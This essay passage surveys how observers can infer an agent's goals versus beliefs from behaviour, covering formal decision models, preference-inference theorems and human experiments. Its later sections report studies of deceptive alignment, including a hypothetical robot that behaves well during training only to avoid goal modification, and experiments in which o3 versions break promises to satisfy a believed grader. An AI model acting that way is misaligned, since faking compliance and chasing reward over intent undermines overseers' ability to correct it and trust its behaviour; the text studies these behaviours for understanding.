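A correction that works well now can become harmful if the part it compensates for improves. One can calculate the harm by extending Rayo and Robson's model. In that model, the best choice of an amount x gives the ancestral signal s a weight of λ, which is that signal's share of the total precision. An individual that knows only the local signal t makes this choice if its utility function includes the penalty k(x − s)², where k = λ/(1 − λ).

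Now suppose that the individual learns s, perhaps from a book about nutrition, and keeps the same utility function.

1. Its best estimate of the ideal amount is now m = λs + (1 − λ)t.
2. It therefore chooses x to maximize −(x − m)² − k(x − s)², leaving out a constant.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (m + ks)/(1 + k), which equals (1 − λ)m + λs.
4. Substituting for m gives x = (2λ − λ²)s + (1 − λ)²t.

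The weight on s has risen from λ to 2λ − λ², because s now influences both what the individual believes and what it wants. With a weight of w on s, the expected squared error is

w² × v(s) + (1 − w)² × v(t),

where v(s) and v(t) are the variances of the two signals. If both variances are 1, then λ is 0.5 and the error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 before the individual learns s. Afterwards w is 0.75, and the error is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. An individual who ignored s altogether would have an error of 1. Counting s twice is therefore better than not counting it, but the individual chose better before it read the book.

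For any two variances, the error after learning s is 1 + λ(1 − λ) times the lowest possible error. It is therefore at most 25% above the minimum, which happens when the signals are equally reliable. In the earlier example of eating before winter, λ is 0.8, and the individual would cut its meal from 22 units to 20.4. Its expected squared error would rise from 3.2 to 3.71.

The remedy is to weaken the liking as the belief improves. Suppose the individual has heard of s but doesn't fully trust it, so that its estimate gives s a weight of μ, somewhere between 0 and λ. The strength of liking that brings the total weight on s back to λ is

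k = (λ − μ)/(1 − λ).

This falls linearly from λ/(1 − λ), when the individual knows nothing about s, to zero, when its estimate gives s full weight. The table shows the result when both variances are 1.

| Weight on s in the estimate | Best strength of liking | Error with the best liking | Error if the liking stays at 1 | Error with no liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.625 |
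| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

An individual that can only keep the liking as it is or lose it entirely should keep it until its estimate gives s a weight of one third. Removing an old correction too early can do more harm than keeping it too long.

An inherited liking cannot follow this schedule within a lifetime unless it is linked to how much the individual has learned. A designer can sometimes supply that link. Sorg and colleagues gave their simulated birds a penalty that depended on the measured errors of each bird's causal model, so the penalty would shrink if the model improved. A fixed penalty for entering the dark room would have remained even after the bird learned to find its way through.

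## Whether behaviour shows where the knowledge sits

Weakening an agent's liking for something as its beliefs improve requires telling the liking and the beliefs apart. A bird that avoids a dark room may dislike the room, or it may expect to waste time there. The designer of a simulated bird can look at the code, but anyone who studies an animal, a person or a large neural network has to rely mainly on its behaviour. Different combinations of probabilities and utilities can often produce the same choices, and the methods for extracting a causal model require the observer to know the agent's goal. Bounded agents also make mistakes, so an observer who sees an odd choice can't be sure whether the agent wanted the result or made an error.

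### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows the environment and can already predict everything a person will do. The observer must split the person's policy π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and limits. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

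For every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π is enough.

As an example, take an animal that eats red berries and leaves brown ones. Each of these three pairs fits its behaviour exactly.

| Planner | Eat red | Leave red | Eat brown | Leave brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
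| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eats red and leaves brown, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

One animal likes everything it does, another wants nothing and acts out of habit, and a third always does what it likes least. All three eat red berries and avoid brown ones. An animal that wants to survive, and knows that red berries are nourishing and brown ones harmful, would do the same.

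Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not rule out the third description, though most people would reject it at once, perhaps because it seems needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
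2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code are enough to produce any of the pairs in the table. All three are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is in each situation, which probably makes it more complex.
4. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to the program. For every realistic pair there is an equally simple one that gives the person the opposite goals.

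Armstrong and Mindermann present the third step as a conjecture. They support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair would have to contain many such details. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right pair had a very short name. The fourth step does not need the conjecture, and it is the most troubling step for anyone who hopes to help a person by working out what they want.

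Watching the person in many environments need not help the observer, though it could if the person were perfectly rational, because the theorem would hold even if the policy included the person's response to every environment and every piece of news. The observer needs assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. For example, the assumption that animals usually get more of what they want than they would by chance rules out the third animal. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

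### Known goals in new conditions

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that maximizes a utility the observer can see and whose causal model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. The observer tries to work out which actions the agent might choose after an intervention fixes the value of a variable.

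In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It now has to treat patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. In the training data, 40% of patients had this level naturally, and their recovery rate was 100% with A and 50% with B. Two causal models that match the training data perfectly can make different predictions about patients who don't naturally have this level.

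| Causal model and treatment | Recovery among the 40% | Recovery among the other 60%, with the drug | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, A | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| First model, B | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Second model, A | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Second model, B | 50% | 100% | 80% |

An AI with the first model will choose A, and one with the second will choose B. Their past behaviour doesn't distinguish them, because the training data include outcomes for the other 60% only at their own blood pressure.

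Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule out a choice. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out B when

P(level and recovery with A) > P(level and recovery with B) + 1 − P(level),

where "level" means that a patient in the training data had the relevant blood pressure. The left side is the worst case for A, in which none of the other patients recover. The right side is the best case for B, in which they all do. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out B. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule it out if more than two thirds of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure. Past behaviour is a good guide to new conditions only if the agent has already met them often.

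Watching an agent that has mastered several environments narrows down the choices it might make. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any choice. A bounded agent is also harder to predict because it may not notice small differences in utility. If 90% of training patients had the relevant level, A's utility would be at least 0.9 and B's at most 0.55. The gap could then be as small as 0.35, so an agent that overlooks differences of less than 0.4 might still choose B.

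The agent's goal may also differ slightly from the one the observer sees. Suppose the observer knows only that when a test shows recovery, the AI also counts the patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. In the original example, the AI might then value A up to 0.64 less than B, or B up to 0.82 less than A. This information alone can never rule out a treatment, however common the relevant blood pressure was in training, because the AI might also count every patient who fails the test as healthy. If the observer also knows that the AI does this for at most 10% of those patients, and 90% of training patients had the relevant blood pressure, then the AI values A at no less than 0.81 and B at no more than about 0.60. The observer can then rule out B, so even rough knowledge of an agent's goal can be enough.

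### Inferring values from the detail of a causal claim

People routinely infer what a speaker cares about, partly from how much detail the speaker includes. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) extend their theory of compressed causal models to listeners. If detail takes effort, a speaker should include it only when it matters to them. A listener who knows any two of three things (the speaker's data, the speaker's values and how detailed the speaker's claim is) should therefore be able to infer the third.

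One of their scenarios concerns the share of students who pass a maths test at four kinds of school.

| Recent immigrant population | Majority-white schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 45% |
| Large | 25% | 10% |

Someone who considers a school adequate if 30% of students pass needs to know only about its immigrant population, while someone whose threshold is 50% also needs to know its racial composition. The first person should be more likely to claim broadly that attending a school with few recent immigrants improves performance, and the second to specify a majority-white school with few recent immigrants.

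In the first experiment, 469 participants chose the graph that a teacher would use to summarize similar data, without the data in front of them. They favoured the simpler graph when the extra detail, race, made no difference, and favoured it less as the difference grew, as in Kinney and Lombrozo's earlier experiments. A strict coding of their written summaries did not show this effect, because many people mentioned race even if only to say that it didn't matter.

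The other experiments tested the three inferences.

- **From data and values to detail.** The 289 participants learned the threshold and picked a claim for a report. They chose the detailed claim significantly more often when the threshold was 50% than when it was 30% (χ² = 65.42 with one degree of freedom).
- **From data and detail to values.** The 147 participants read one teacher's broad claim and another's detailed claim. When asked which teacher had the 30% threshold, 68% chose the one who made the broad claim, compared with the 50% expected by chance.
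- **From detail and values to data.** The 416 participants chose which of three data sets a teacher had seen. The sets differed mainly in the pass rate at schools with few recent immigrants and no white majority, which was 25%, 45% or 55%. People chose the first set more often after a detailed claim and the last more often after a broad one. The threshold also affected their choices, largely as the theory predicts.

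These results show which inferences people draw, but they don't measure how often the inferences are right. All the speakers were fictional, and a "value" was only one of two thresholds. The inference also assumes that detail takes about the same effort for everyone. An animal that distinguishes dark berries from light ones may have a use for the difference, or may just have good colour vision. In the experiment with falling balls, people remembered some obstacles that could not affect the outcome, so detail is an imperfect sign of value.

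### Fitting an agent's limits and beliefs

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, offer a more general method. The investigator specifies a planner whose adjustable parameters may describe the agent's goals, beliefs and limits, then looks for the values that best reproduce the observed behaviour. Because of the result about planners and rewards, the investigator must fix some parameters in advance and estimate the rest.

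Their example describes an agent's limits with three parameters. Flexibility is how readily the agent departs from its default actions, and it works much like the penalty for departing from habit. Optimism is how far the agent's beliefs lean towards a favourable view of the world, and adaptivity is how readily it accepts surprising changes in its beliefs.

They tested the method on simulated doctors who could keep testing a patient or make a diagnosis. Half of the patients were ill, and each test was 70% accurate. Each test reduced the doctor's reward by 1, a correct diagnosis added 10, and a wrong one subtracted 36. The chance of illness is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waited for the third positive test, but two biased doctors stopped after the second. One overestimated how much the tests revealed. If it took them to be 80% accurate, for instance,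 it would put the chance of illness at 94% after two positive tests. The other read the evidence correctly but acted on less of it, because it was poor at adapting its beliefs.

A standard method that infers rewards by assuming that agents are rational underestimated how much both doctors cared about errors. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good for one doctor, and 2.6 times for the other, when the true figure was 3.6. The estimates were too low because the method treated faults in the doctors' reasoning as a lack of concern about errors. The bounded model distinguished the two doctors, but it was given the correct utilities from the start. The test therefore shows that an investigator who knows an agent's goal can distinguish several of its limits, but not that anyone can recover goals, beliefs and limits together.

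Jarrett and colleagues applied their method to records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which doctors decided whether to order brain scans. Doctors appeared much less optimistic about patients over 75, women and carriers of a genetic risk factor. But the analysis assumed that a scan had the same cost for every patient. If doctors considered scans more worthwhile for some patients, this difference in values could have appeared in the results as a difference in beliefs. Jarrett and colleagues describe their estimates as "as-if" interpretations, and leave open which parameters can be identified from behaviour.

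### Goals that a system has and goals that it only models

Designers face the same ambiguity when they train an AI system to meet an objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that training selects a system by its behaviour, not by the goal behind it. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If the designers reward light, a system whose goal is light and one whose goal is to press the button will behave identically.

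A system can learn the designers' objective in two ways. Training may make the objective the system's own goal, or the system may just represent it in its causal model, as a fact about what the designers reward. In the second case, the system's own goal may be entirely different.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that moves around a small grid for five rounds. The designers want it to reach corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The first two rounds are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the designers will change its goal to A. A robot that knows this can go to B in the first round and reach it only once in total, or it can go to A twice, avoid modification, and reach B in the last three rounds. The second plan reaches B more often, so during training the robot behaves just like one whose goal is to reach A.

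This requires the robot to have a goal that extends beyond the current round, to know what the designers are selecting for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues presented such behaviour as hypothetical.

They also describe a system whose goal "points to" its model of the objective, so that it wants whatever it believes the designers want. Changing the objective could in principle distinguish all three robots. If the designers announced that they now wanted corner C, and each robot was sure that nobody would modify it again, the robot that wanted A would go to A, the one that wanted B would go to B, and the one that wanted whatever the designers wanted would go to C. If modification were still possible, all three might go to C. The test therefore has to change the robot's beliefs about being watched as well as its beliefs about the objective.

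### Changing a model's beliefs about what earns reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed language models' beliefs in roughly this way. They asked whether a model tries to do what its developers intend or what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. The two goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

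The researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one test, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the second learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. A model that simply valued honesty would keep the promise in either case.

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run designed to improve its abilities and without safety training.

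| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Most of the late version's honesty in the second condition therefore depended on its beliefs about the grader rather than on a fixed preference for honesty. In coding tests, later versions also leaned more towards the grader's supposed preferences. Their response to conflicts that did not involve a grader changed much less, which suggests they had not simply become more sensitive to everything in the documents. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

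Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a model might not believe a strange claim in its instructions, or might recognize it as a test. In one such case, gpt-5.5 noticed the contrast between grader and user, and submitted the code the user would prefer. Training on documents also has side effects. Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the original model, perhaps because training on so many documents about honesty had made honesty more prominent. Comparing two copies trained on similar documents removes some, but not necessarily all, of this influence.

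The experiment does not show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Also convincing the model that the grader's verdict no longer has any consequences could help distinguish the two, because the model would then lose interest in approval if it wanted it only as a means, and keep wanting it otherwise.

### Interventions that separate the cases

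The same procedure works for eating berries. The experimenter breaks the causal link that makes eating them worthwhile, makes sure the agent knows this, and watches whether it still wants to eat them. For example, an animal might learn that the rest of its diet now supplies the vitamin, and that eating berries still takes some effort.

| What led the animal to eat berries | Eats right after learning of the change | Opens an unfamiliar box to get berries | Eats after long experience of the change |
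|---|---|---|---|
| A full causal model | No | No | No |
| A derived value for eating | Yes | Yes | No |
| A liking for eating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A habit | Yes | No | Yes, unless the habit fades |

The first column separates a full causal model from the other three cases. The box then separates a habit from a derived value or a liking, because a habit is tied to a familiar action, provided that the animal can work out that opening the box leads to berries. The last column separates a liking from a derived value, because further experience will correct only the derived value. The test of rats with devalued food works like the first column, except that the experimenters changed the value of the food rather than the link between lever and food.

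An animal that ignored the news would look like one that simply liked the berries. The experimenter can check for this by offering another choice that depends on the same fact. If the animal stops digging for a root that it ate only for the vitamin, it has understood the change, and something else must explain its continued appetite for berries. This test cannot distinguish a liking from a belief that evidence cannot change, such as the inherited belief in Smith's model of famine.

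Giving an agent a new goal can still show whether its knowledge sits in its causal model or its utility function. Suppose a person who always eats berries is offered money to plan a diet for a stranger who lacks a vitamin found in berries. If the person believes that berries supply the vitamin, they can use that belief to plan the diet. A liking for berries alone would give them no reason to expect that berries will help anyone else.

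Correcting a false belief can reveal a goal that the mistake had hidden. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns the truth and then stops, whereas a robot that wanted a clean room would keep cleaning.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all of these tests, because any goal can be paired with a planner that would produce the same results. The tests assume that the agent pursues what it wants with some success and applies what it has learned to more than one choice. An agent that knows it is being tested and cares about the result may satisfy both assumptions and still mislead the observer.
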